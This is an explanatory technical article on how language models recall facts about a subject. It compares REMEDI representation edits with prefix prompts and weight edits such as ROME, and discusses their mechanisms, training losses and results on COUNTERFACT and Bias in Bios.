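# Editing what a language model attributes to a subject: representation edits compared with prompts and weight edits

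## Subjects, attributes and three ways to supply a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. After training on a very large body of writing, it can complete many sentences with correct facts. Given "To cross London Bridge, one should travel to", a model will often continue with the South Bank of the Thames. But another London Bridge is in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, and someone writing about that one needs a different continuation.

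There are three main ways to supply a language model with a fact about a subject such as London Bridge. The first is to state the fact in the prompt, the text from which the model continues. The second is to alter the numbers that the model computes for "London Bridge" while it runs. The third is to change the model's weights.

The *subject* is the person, place, thing or concept that a statement is about, and an *attribute* is a property ascribed to the subject. In "London Bridge is located in Arizona", the subject is London Bridge and the attribute is "is located in Arizona". Simple facts can be split further into a subject, a *relation* and an *object*. In "Megan Rapinoe plays soccer", the relation is "plays sport" and the object is "soccer".

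### One sentence on its way through the model

The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, so the London Bridge prompt has about nine: To, cross, London, Bridge, the comma, one, should, travel, to. Rarer names take several tokens, such as Mand-el-bro-t for Mandelbrot. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found that 87% of the names in a standard test set had two or more tokens.

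Each token becomes a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of *layers*. GPT-J, a model from 2021 that many of the early editing experiments used, has 28 of them. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its *hidden representation* at that layer. A layer adds two updates to the vector it receives:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here i is the token's position and ℓ the layer, a comes from the *attention* sublayer and m from the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer.

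Attention, which consists of several *heads*, is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. At each position, each head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to mix the vectors there, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the position's own vector. If "to" gives "Bridge" a large weight, then "to" *attends* to "Bridge". Because no position can attend to a later one, the vector at "London" is the same as it would be in "To cross London on foot", and "Bridge" is the first position where the model can represent the whole name.

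The MLP sublayer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers often describe this as a memory, in which a pattern in the incoming vector causes the sublayer to add associated content.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position, "to", into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Anything the model has computed about the bridge can therefore affect the next word only if attention moves it to that position.

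### From the subject to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives what is now the usual account of factual recall. The vector at the last token of the subject's name is called the *subject representation*. In the early and middle layers, MLP sublayers enrich this vector with many attributes of the subject, whether or not the sentence will use them. Meanwhile, attention carries the relation to the final position. In the upper layers, attention heads at that position then read the requested attribute out of the subject representation.

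Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts that the model completed correctly. To find out where information travels, they stopped the final position from attending to chosen words across a band of neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, in earlier layers.

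They also looked at what the subject representation contains by converting it to vocabulary scores, as if it were the model's final output. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top tokens include Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the raw token vectors of the name, before any layer has run, that share was at most about 19% in GPT-2. Zeroing the MLP updates in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

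For the read-out, they checked whether any attention update to the final position already had the eventual answer as its top token. In GPT-2, this happened for 68.2% of the queries. The answer had ranked around 1,000th in the subject representation, so the heads select it over many higher-ranked tokens. However, nearly a third of the queries had no such update, and converting a middle-layer vector to vocabulary scores is only an approximation.

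The outline has held up on newer models, with amendments. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied hidden representations from one prompt into another, for instance from a prompt about the capital of Japan into one about the capital of France, and checked whether the answer switched to Tokyo. In early layers, copying the vector at the subject's token switched the answer 90–100% of the time, compared with about 2% for the vector at the final token. In late layers, the figures were 2–4% at the subject and 88–97% at the final token. Across four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, the relation took effect at the final position 10 to 16 layers before the specific answer did. This implies that editing the subject's vector does almost nothing once the attention heads have read from it.

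The relation also affects which heads read from the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that swapping the relation makes some heads attend less to the subject and others more, and that the heads most sensitive to the swap help cause the correct answer. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single linear map approximates the whole read-out for some relations.

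Enrichment is quick but hard to trace to one place in the model. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's vectors at some layer and fed the frozen copy to every layer above. On average, the model could still give the right answer when the vectors were frozen at about layer 5 of 32 or later in Llama 3.1 8B, and at about layer 8 of 36 or later in Qwen3 8B. Yet a typical fact needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for about four facts in five, a different set of layers could also work.

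The relative contribution of MLP and attention sublayers also varies by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the early MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models the early attention sublayers contributed more.

The phrase "subject representation" can mislead in two ways. First, the representation contains some kinds of facts more often than others. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write freely about various subjects. The right country appeared for 96% of cities, and the right mother for 10% of people. Second, the vector at the subject's last token does not hold everything about the subject, sometimes not even its full name. Morand and colleagues could get the model Phi-2 to regenerate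 the full name from that vector alone 64% of the time, compared with 93% when it could also copy from the original text.

### Where a new fact can enter

A model draws on *parametric* knowledge, which comes from training and is stored in the weights (the numbers in the network's matrices), and *contextual* knowledge, which comes from the text it is given. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) gives an example of each. That bananas are fruits is parametric knowledge, while "I poured out the bottle" supplies the contextual fact that the bottle is now empty.

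The text of a prompt can conflict with what a model has memorised, and the model does not always follow the text (Augenstein, 2026, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*). In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that, for example, state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time on average, and larger models tended to do so more often.

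A *prefix prompt* supplies the fact through context, by putting "London Bridge is located in Arizona." before the question. The weights don't change, so the MLP sublayers still supply the old attributes whenever the name appears. Later positions can attend to the added tokens, but nothing forces them to. Whether the model's answer reflects the new fact depends on how much weight the attention heads give the statement and how strong the old association is.

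A *representation edit* skips that step. The operator runs the model on the question, and at a chosen layer adds an *edit vector* to the subject representation:

h_new = h + v

The later layers then run as usual, but the attention heads that would have read "London" from that position read the changed vector instead. REMEDI, a method of this kind by Hernandez, Li and Andreas, computes v from a sentence stating the attribute and changes one token's vector at one layer.

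The edit has limited reach even within a single text. Later tokens can still attend to the unedited subject in the layers below the edit. If the model writes "London Bridge" again, the new mention gets its own vector without the addition, although it can attend to the edited one. An experiment by Hochman and colleagues suggests that the lower layers can matter. They supplied the finished representation of one subject to the upper layers while the lower layers held the representation of another. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer in about 56% of cases and Qwen3 8B in 44%, so in many cases the answer also depended on what other positions could read from the subject in the lower layers.

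A *weight edit* changes the model's parameters. ROME, the best-known example, alters one MLP matrix so that the subject's name retrieves a new vector. The model then uses the changed matrix on every later input, whatever its topic.

| | Prefix prompt | Representation edit | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | As long as the statement stays in the model's context | For the run in which the operator applies it | Until someone restores the old weights |
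| Who can see it | Anyone who can read the whole prompt | Whoever controls the running model; the text shows no trace | Whoever can compare the weights with the originals; the text shows no trace |
| Which inputs it touches | Those that contain the statement, including anything they say about other subjects | The mentions of the subject that the operator picks | Potentially all of them |
| What access it needs | The prompt | The hidden representations | The weights |

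COUNTERFACT, a benchmark of false replacement facts, provides numbers for the third row. One of its scores measures whether facts about similar but distinct subjects stay the same after an edit. On GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues measured 79.1 out of 100 for ROME and 10.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact. The prefix prompt and REMEDI both scored 100. REMEDI gets a perfect score by design, because it adds no vector when the question concerns a different subject, and the same is presumably true of the prompt. The lower scores for ROME and fine-tuning show how much a weight edit can affect facts about other subjects.

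### Why a readable attribute may do nothing

The obvious way to find the edit vector for "is located in Arizona" is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden representation whether the subject has the attribute. If the probe is accurate, the direction it uses to detect the attribute should also work as the edit vector.

An accurate probe shows only that the information can be decoded, and later layers may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, uses the information that probes find. They trained a probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the representation, and repeated this until no linear probe could do much better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words.

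A probe could read part of speech with 92% accuracy, and deleting that information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so BERT was using part-of-speech information. A probe could also read where phrases begin, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much the deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy.

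*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a recent model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It took a truthfulness probe and split the model's representation into thousands of separate features. Only about 12% of the features with the most weight in the probe were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features ranked highly only in the probe and 1% for random features. The result covers one probe at one layer, and on held-out statements the difference between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against 8.5%.

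A probe's success in reading information from a vector may not show whether that vector affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes mismatches of both kinds in image models that count objects. A probe reads the count well from some final-layer vectors that no longer affect the answer, while some middle-layer vectors change the answer even though a probe gets little from them.

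A model can also encode a fact that it fails to state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the hidden representations of three models to rank candidate answers to about 1,700 questions. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the models' output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

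Tests that measure only behaviour give similar evidence for much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the tested facts when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer. When asked about the facts in other ways, without intermediate reasoning, the models failed to recall 25–33% of them.

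An editor built from a probe could thus write "Arizona" into the subject representation in a way that every probe detects, and the model might still direct the traveller to the South Bank. Hernandez, Li and Andreas therefore train REMEDI on the model's outputs. They insert the edited vector into the running model, measure the probability of a continuation that fits the new attribute, and adjust the editor to raise that probability. Editing along a direction that the model doesn't use has no effect on the probability, so training doesn't favour that direction.

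## How REMEDI turns a sentence into an edit of the subject

REMEDI, short for "representation mediation", trains only one matrix, W, and one vector, b, while the language model stays frozen. In GPT-J, where a hidden representation has 4,096 numbers, W has about 17 million entries, compared with the model's 6 billion parameters.

A training example has four parts: a prompt, the subject's position in it, a text stating the attribute, and a continuation that fits a subject with that attribute. Hernandez and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "John went to work at", the subject "John", the attribute "plays the oboe" and the continuation "the concert hall".

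### From the sentence to the edit vector

Once someone has trained W and b, an edit takes six steps:

1. Choose a layer. All the vectors below come from that layer.
2. Run the model on the prompt and take h_entity, the subject representation.
3. Run the model separately on a sentence that states the attribute, such as "London Bridge is located in Arizona". Average the vectors of the tokens after the subject's name to get h_attr.
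4. Compute the edit vector, W h_attr + b.
5. Replace the subject representation by z = h_entity + W h_attr + b.
6. Let the remaining layers run and the model continue the text.

Step 4 applies an *affine map* to h_attr, multiplying it by a matrix and then adding a constant vector. This is needed because the model produced h_attr while processing the words "is located in Arizona", and it may represent a bridge that stands in Arizona quite differently. The map converts the first form of representation into the second.

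REMEDI computes the edit vector from the attribute sentence alone and adds it to the subject representation at step 5, so it doesn't adjust the edit to what the model already associates with the subject. The vector can still contain a little information about the subject, because the attribute tokens can attend to the name before them. Averaging also discards most of the word order, particularly in low layers, where each token's representation contains little information about its neighbours.

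### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a hidden representation had only two numbers, and that these were directly the model's scores for the words "nurse" and "lawyer". Anita's representation is h_entity = (2, 0). To turn scores into probabilities, a model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the probability of "lawyer" is

e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 0.12

Now let the attribute sentence, perhaps one about Anita's law office, have the average representation h_attr = (1, 1). Adding that vector directly would give (3, 1) and leave the probability of "lawyer" at 0.12, because both scores would rise equally. Suppose, however, that training has produced a W with rows (0, −1) and (2, 1), and b = 0. Then:

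W h_attr = (0·1 − 1·1, 2·1 + 1·1) = (−1, 3)

z = (2, 0) + (−1, 3) = (1, 3)

The probability of "lawyer" is now e³ / (e¹ + e³) = 0.88.

The same W works for other attributes. A sentence with the representation (0, −1) would give the edit vector (1, −1), which makes "nurse" more likely. W also works for other subjects, though the edit is not always large enough to change the most likely answer. If the model strongly associates someone with nursing and represents them as (5, 0), the lawyer edit gives (4, 3). The probability of "lawyer" rises from 0.007 to 0.27, but "nurse" is still more likely.

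In a real model, the coordinates aren't word scores, and many nonlinear layers lie between the edit and the answer. Nobody could write a suitable W by hand, so REMEDI learns it through training.

### What the training rewards

The training program scores the edited model's output with a *loss*, a number that is lower the better the edit worked. It then traces back through the frozen model how each entry of W and b affected the loss, and adjusts them slightly. The loss is a weighted sum:

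L = L_tgt + λ₁ L_prior + λ₂ L_KL

The target term is L_tgt = −log p(new answer), where p is the probability after the edit. In the example above, the edit lowers L_tgt from 2.13 to 0.13. The other two terms alone would at best train the editor to suppress the old answer, not to produce the new one.

The term for the old answer is L_prior = log p(old answer), so lowering it makes the old answer less likely. Raising the probability of the new answer doesn't necessarily do this, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. "Arizona" could rise from almost nothing to 30% by taking probability from other words, while "the South Bank" stayed at 40% and remained the more likely answer. Hernandez and colleagues include the term for subjects with such strong prior associations. They leave it out (λ₁ = 0) for the other two tasks, one of which uses bare first names that should have no fixed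 occupation.

There is some evidence that successful edits both promote the new answer and suppress the old one inside the model. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) measured how much each layer contributed to the old and new answers before and after editing GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B with prompting and three kinds of weight edit, including ROME. In all four cases, attention in the middle-to-late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and MLP sublayers together suppressed the old one. They did not test REMEDI. ROME's loss has no term for the old answer, so suppression can evidently happen without one, and L_prior may help without being necessary.

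The stability term, L_KL, covers the tokens between the subject and the answer. In "To cross London Bridge, one should travel to", the edit should change what comes after the last "to", but the model should still expect "one" after the comma. The term compares the model's predictions with and without the edit at each of these positions, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(p_edited ‖ p_original) = Σ p_edited log(p_edited / p_original)

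The sum is over the vocabulary, and it is large when the edited model gives a high probability to a word that the original model gave a very low one. Without this term, an editor could reach a low loss with vectors that make the model predict the new answer everywhere.

The term discourages this strongly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the original model gives "Arizona" a 1 in 10,000 chance of directly following "London Bridge", and the edit raises that to 1 in 2 while the other words keep their relative proportions. The divergence at this position is about 3.9, which adds about 39 to the loss with the weight that Hernandez and colleagues use for COUNTERFACT, λ₂ = 10. The same increase at the end of the prompt, where the edit is meant to produce it, lowers the target term by only 8.5.

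*Results*, an undated log on an MIT server, contains an example of the collapse. The log apparently comes from REMEDI's development and covers a run on GPT2-XL with the intermediate-token term switched off. One edit, at layer 3, was meant to make Swedish the language of the Finnish city of Rovaniemi. The model then continued "The law in Rovaniemi declares the language" with the word "Swedish" ten times in a row. Other edits produced strings of "Canada" and "ecology". The run also used a different divergence penalty, with a low weight, so the missing term may not be the only cause. GPT-J also sometimes repeats itself under the published settings, and even when prompted without any edit.

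Hernandez and colleagues give a reason for each term, but they don't report what happens when they remove just one, so we don't know how much each contributes.

### Training data

REMEDI needs a separate editor for each kind of data. Hernandez and colleagues trained editors on 5,000 examples from each of three datasets and tested them on another 5,000.

| Dataset | Subjects | Attribute text | λ₁ | Layer in GPT-J |
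|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTERFACT | Known people, places and things, such as Megan Rapinoe | A false fact, in different words from the test prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Bias in Bios | People identified only by first name, such as Anita | A sentence from a professional biography | 0 | 12 |
| McRae Norms | Everyday concepts, such as olive | A feature that people associate with some other concept | 0 | 12 |

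For COUNTERFACT and Bias in Bios, 500 examples were set aside to check progress. Training used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 for at most 20 passes through the data, and stopped early if the loss on the set-aside examples had not improved for two passes. The editors for these two datasets trained only on prompts with no background text about the subject, so none of their training prompts stated the attribute, although the prompts in one of the later tests do.

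The map has a different task in each of the three datasets. In COUNTERFACT, the attribute text always ends with the new answer. For example, the text used to make Viktor Klonaridis a quarterback ends in "They play as quarterback", and the edit has to make "quarterback" more likely. The map could do well just by carrying that word over to the subject.

In Bias in Bios, the editor often has to infer the occupation. The first sentence of a biography tends to name it, so Hernandez and colleagues used a later one. The editor must then get from a sentence about a law office, for example, to "attorney". For McRae Norms, they paired features that tend to occur together, such as being made of metal and being shiny. They inserted one and trained the editor to raise the probability of a word from the other. Both tasks require W to capture which properties go together, so success on them is better evidence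 that the edit changes what the model attributes to the subject.

### Why known facts seem to need an early edit

To choose the layers, Hernandez and colleagues trained an editor for every layer of GPT-J and tested each on 1,000 examples. They combined the quality scores for each task into one average. On COUNTERFACT, early layers consistently did better than later ones, and they chose layer 1, which is the second of 28 because their code numbers the layers from 0. For the other two tasks, early and middle layers did about equally well, and they chose layer 12.

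They guess that REMEDI has to intervene early to override what the model learned in training. This fits the usual account of factual recall. An edit at layer 1 changes the vector before the MLP sublayers have added most of the subject's attributes, so they retrieve facts for a vector that already partly represents an Arizona bridge. By layer 12, the model has already added facts about London, and the edit has to override them. The timing would matter less for a bare "Anita", because the name isn't tied to a known occupation.

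Hernandez and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. COUNTERFACT differs from the other two tasks in the fame of its subjects, but it is also the only one with the old-answer term and the only one where the attribute text contains the answer word. At layer 1, the vector for "Arizona" is still close to the raw token vector, which could make the word easier to carry over.

The finding also applies only to edits at the subject's name. MEGA, a method by Cao and colleagues, changes representations across a range of middle and late layers. Editing layers 15 to 40 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers made the model produce the new answer for 99% of 120 COUNTERFACT facts. So late edits can work well, but they have to change the vectors from which the model is forming its answer, because the subject's own vector has already had most of its effect.

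### One map for many subjects and attributes

After training, each new REMEDI edit takes one run of the model on the attribute sentence and one matrix multiplication. Many other methods, such as ROME from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), run a new search for every fact. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the prompt follows various random texts. A divergence penalty on the prompt "Space Needle is a" is meant to preserve the model's basic description of the building.

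*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) also changes representations, but fits a separate map for each fact. A language model or a human expert first writes paraphrases and implications of the fact. For a new US president, these would include prompts about the president's son. The model being edited processes each prompt twice, once unchanged and once with added text that leads it to the new answer. SAKE computes the affine map that turns the mean and covariance of the first set of vectors into those of the second. At run time, it applies this map to the last token's vector in the final layer.

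SAKE thus takes more work per fact than REMEDI but needs no general training set. It also fits the implications of a fact explicitly, whereas with REMEDI the model must infer them from the edited subject.

A shared map is only useful if it works for attributes outside its training data. Hernandez and colleagues checked this on the 5,000 COUNTERFACT test cases:

| | Attribute seen in training | Attribute not seen |
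|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 3,311 | 1,689 |
| Efficacy | 99.5 | 95.5 |
| Consistency | 29.5 | 30.8 |
| Fluency | 474.5 | 508.6 |
| Essence | 23.9 | 26.5 |

*Efficacy* is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if another word is more likely than both. *Consistency* measures how closely the model's text resembles Wikipedia passages about subjects that really have the attribute. *Fluency* drops when the text becomes repetitive, and *essence* is higher when the model still describes the subject much as it did before the edit.

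REMEDI lost four points of efficacy on new attributes and did slightly better on every other measure. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the editor may have overfitted to the training attributes. In that case, it would push those attributes harder than necessary and make the rest of the text somewhat worse.

The result is good evidence that W is not just a lookup table, but the test was fairly easy. An attribute counted as unseen if its exact wording was absent from the training data, so it could still pair a new city with a familiar relation, and its text still ended with the answer word. The result doesn't show that an editor trained on COUNTERFACT could insert the kind of attribute found in a biography.

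Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) extended this idea in *HyperSteer* by replacing the affine map with a transformer that turns any written instruction, such as one to answer in C++ syntax, into a vector to add to the model's representations. An AI judge scored each result from 0 to 2 on how well it followed the instruction, how well it answered the original prompt and how fluent it was. Sun and colleagues combined these into one score.

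| Model and method | Instructions seen in training | Instructions not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 |
| Gemma-2-2B, prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt | 1.075 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer scored slightly higher than a prompt on instructions from its training set but lower on new ones. Its score on new instructions rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training instructions, up to about 16,000. This suggests that REMEDI might improve with more than its 5,000 examples per task, although HyperSteer differs from REMEDI in that it adds its vector at every token and mostly deals with topics and styles.

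The version of HyperSteer in the table takes as input both the instruction and the model's representations of the prompt to be edited. It scored 0.608 on new instructions with the 2-billion-parameter model, while a version given only the instruction scored 0.373. REMEDI's edit vector also ignores the model's current representation of the subject, so an editor that took it into account might do better, for instance by making a larger edit when an existing association is strong.

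### The size of the edit vectors

In the two-dimensional example, the edit vector is about 3.2 long and the original representation is 2 long. The difference can be far larger in real edits. Hernandez and colleagues found that the average edit vector for COUNTERFACT and McRae Norms was many times longer than the subject representation. For Bias in Bios, it was much shorter.

They suggest that an edited representation may need to be large for attention heads in later layers to attend to it. The loss trains the editor to make the model write about the attribute, and one way to do that is to produce an edit vector that dominates the representation. A large vector would also be harder for later layers to dilute when they add the subject's old attributes to it.

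Neither the old-answer term nor the early layer can be the whole cause of the large edit vectors. McRae Norms has large edit vectors without the old-answer term, and its edits take place at layer 12, the same layer as the small edits for Bias in Bios.

It's not clear that the edited representations are abnormal for GPT-J. The average subject representation has a length of over 1,500 in Bias in Bios and less than 100 in COUNTERFACT, so the model handles vectors of very different lengths. But that doesn't show that such a large vector is normal for a subject like London Bridge at layer 1. When the edit vector is several times longer than the original, their sum also points mostly in the direction of the attribute, which may be one reason some subjects lose their identity after an edit.

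### What the method requires

Hernandez and colleagues name the need for training data as REMEDI's main limitation. Editing a new kind of fact with REMEDI requires examples that each contain a prompt, a subject, an attribute and a target word, while a prefix prompt requires no training examples. Collecting thousands of examples would rarely be worthwhile for a handful of edits.

Like any representation edit, REMEDI needs access to the model's hidden representations, which the public interfaces of commercial models generally don't allow. Training an editor also requires tracing the loss back through the model. Hernandez, Li and Andreas warn in the notes to their *REMEDI* code that this makes GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, too big for most single graphics processors.

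Finally, REMEDI requires the operator to specify where the subject appears in the text. This is easy in COUNTERFACT, where the prompts contain the subject's name and the dataset marks it. In ordinary text, a bridge might appear as "the bridge", "it" or "the crossing at Lake Havasu", and the operator would have to decide which of these to edit. The Bias in Bios experiments avoid much of this difficulty by leaving out sentences that mention the person more than once and editing the last mention before the answer.

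With REMEDI, the operator decides whether a prompt concerns the edited fact and points to the token to edit. SAKE doesn't need the subject's position, and applies an edit when the prompt is close enough to the examples for that fact. Scialanga and colleagues found that a looser threshold applies the edit to more paraphrases but also changes the answers to more unrelated prompts.

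## When the prompt states a fact and the model ignores it

A model can have a fact in its prompt and still answer as if it didn't. Hernandez and colleagues call this a failure of *context integration*. In one case, they gave GPT-J a sentence about the counties Anita's legal office serves, followed by "Anita has the occupation of". GPT-J wrote that she was a Licensed Practical Nurse, and then that she had been practising law for over 30 years. The sentence evidently influenced the text, but not the occupation GPT-J gave her.

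### The occupation experiment

The example comes from the experiment with Bias in Bios, a dataset of roughly 397,000 biographies, each labeled with the person's occupation. Given one sentence about someone identified only by first name, the model ranks 28 occupations by probability. The answer is correct if the person's true occupation ranks first. REMEDI computes its edit vector from the same sentence.

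Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J with and without the sentence in the prompt, and with and without the edit. They repeated the experiment on the smaller GPT2-XL and the larger Llama-2-13b. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Sentence in prompt | Sentence in prompt, plus edit | Name only | Name only, plus edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 7.9 | 8.4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-J | 55 | 71 | 5 | 66 |
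| Llama-2-13b | 71 | 72 | 4 | 64 |

Given only a name, GPT-J does about as well as guessing, which would be right 3.6% of the time. Adding the biographical sentence to the prompt raises its accuracy to 55%, and applying the edit as well raises it to 71%, even though the editor was never trained on prompts that contained a biography.

The most informative figure is the 66% for the edit alone, where the prompt contains nothing about the person and GPT-J has only the edit vector to use. The first column supplies the same sentence as text, and the vector does 11 points better. For many of the sentences that GPT-J failed to use, its hidden representations must therefore have contained enough to identify the occupation, but that information did not reach the answer.

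The comparison gives the edit an advantage, because the editor trained on 5,000 labelled biographies and the prompt contained no solved examples. Some of the gain may come from the editor learning which kinds of sentence go with each of the 28 occupations. A prompt with a few solved examples would have been a fairer comparison.

The generated texts show which details the edit conveys. After the edit, GPT-J described Anita as an attorney and a member of the Texas and Dallas County bar associations. The counties in her biography are in Virginia, so the edit conveyed her profession but not where she works. Emily's sentence is about treating injuries to children's arms and legs. GPT-J called her a physical therapist with the sentence in the prompt and a surgeon after the edit. Jamie trains athletes, mainly golfers. GPT-J called him a professional golfer with the sentence in the prompt and a professor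 of dietetics after the edit, but the sentence doesn't make his occupation clear. Some of the biographies are probably too vague for any method to get right.

Hernandez and colleagues also list failures:

- **Repetition.** Joy teaches in a women's studies programme, and the edited model gave her one professorship after another, in psychology, sociology, anthropology, English and so on.
- **A wrong edit.** Mason graduated from a dental school and became an attorney.
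- **A partial edit.** Ronald writes about the American Civil War and became a professor, but of psychology instead of history.

With the edit alone, GPT-J still ranked a wrong occupation first in about a third of the cases, although the paper describes wrong edits as rare.

Results from the other two models suggest that such an edit is useful when a model makes little use of its prompt. GPT2-XL makes almost no use of the sentence in its prompt, and the edit alone raises its score from 1% to 27%. Restoring the sentence lowers the score to 8.4%, so the text seems to interfere with the edit. Llama-2-13b scores 71% with the text alone, more than with the edit alone, and using both adds only one point. The edit also made the text it generated somewhat more repetitive.

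An edit like this helps most when a model extracts the right information from a sentence and then doesn't use it. Llama-2-13b already uses most of the information in its prompts. Its remaining errors probably come from vague or misinterpreted sentences, and an edit vector computed from a misinterpreted sentence would contain the same mistake.

### Predicting errors with the edit vector

Researchers can also use edit vectors to read a representation. If adding a vector makes GPT-J treat a bridge as being in Arizona, then GPT-J may place a bridge there without an edit when the bridge's representation already points in that direction.

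Hernandez and colleagues measure this with the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. They compute one edit vector, d, for the attribute that the answer should reflect and one for a competing attribute. The method predicts an error if

h_entity · d_competing > h_entity · d_expected

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, Anita's representation was (2, 0), the lawyer edit was (−1, 3) and the nurse edit was (1, −1). Her score is −2 for lawyer and 2 for nurse, so the method predicts that the model will wrongly call her a nurse. The lawyer edit changes her representation to (1, 3) and her scores to 8 for lawyer and −2 for nurse, so the method no longer predicts an error.

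They tested the method on COUNTERFACT in two ways. In the first, the prompt gives no information about London Bridge, and the method predicts whether GPT-J will prefer a false location to the true one. In the second, the prompt says that the bridge is in Arizona, and the method predicts whether GPT-J will still prefer London.

The table gives two scores for each test. *F1* combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors the method catches. *Phi* also counts the cases where the method correctly raises no alarm. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing.

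| Method | Stored facts: F1 | Stored facts: phi | Facts in the prompt: F1 | Facts in the prompt: phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute vectors without REMEDI's map | .34 | .17 | .34 | .08 |
| Probe trained on true facts | .33 | .21 | .38 | .18 |
| Probe trained on GPT-J's own answers | .53 | .43 | .40 | .21 |
| REMEDI | .39 | .26 | .42 | .24 |
| REMEDI on a GPT-J with random weights | .54 | .09 | .51 | .04 |
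| Predictor trained on labelled errors | .94 | .93 | .94 | .93 |

The model with random weights is a control, since it has learned no facts. It still has a higher F1 than the trained GPT-J, because a high F1 is easier to get when errors are common. A random model should choose the wrong answer about half the time, so guessing by coin flip which answers are wrong would give an F1 of about .5. GPT-J gets only 16% of the stored facts wrong, so the same guessing would give about .25. Guessing has a phi of 0 for both models, and the control's phi is far below REMEDI's.

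REMEDI's own scores are low, with an F1 of .42 and a phi of .24. GPT-J ignores the fact in a COUNTERFACT prompt about one time in five. At that rate, these scores would fit a detector that flags 30 of every 100 prompts and catches about half of the 20 errors, so roughly two flags in three would be false. The predictor trained on labelled errors does much better, but it needs a record of when GPT-J was right and wrong.

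REMEDI does nearly as well on facts in the prompt as on stored facts, even though its training prompts contained no facts. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that language models represent both kinds of fact similarly. Results from the other two models give little support for this. In GPT2-XL, phi is .01 for facts in the prompt and .05 for stored facts, and in Llama-2-13b it is .07 and .19.

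In practice, the operator must also know the right attribute in advance and have a plausible alternative to compare it with. Someone who knows that much could often just check the model's answer.

### How often current models follow a contradicting prompt

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that most of their example prompts work on GPT-4 without editing. They add that stronger models still ignore their context, but in subtler ways and on more complex prompts. Newer measurements largely support this.

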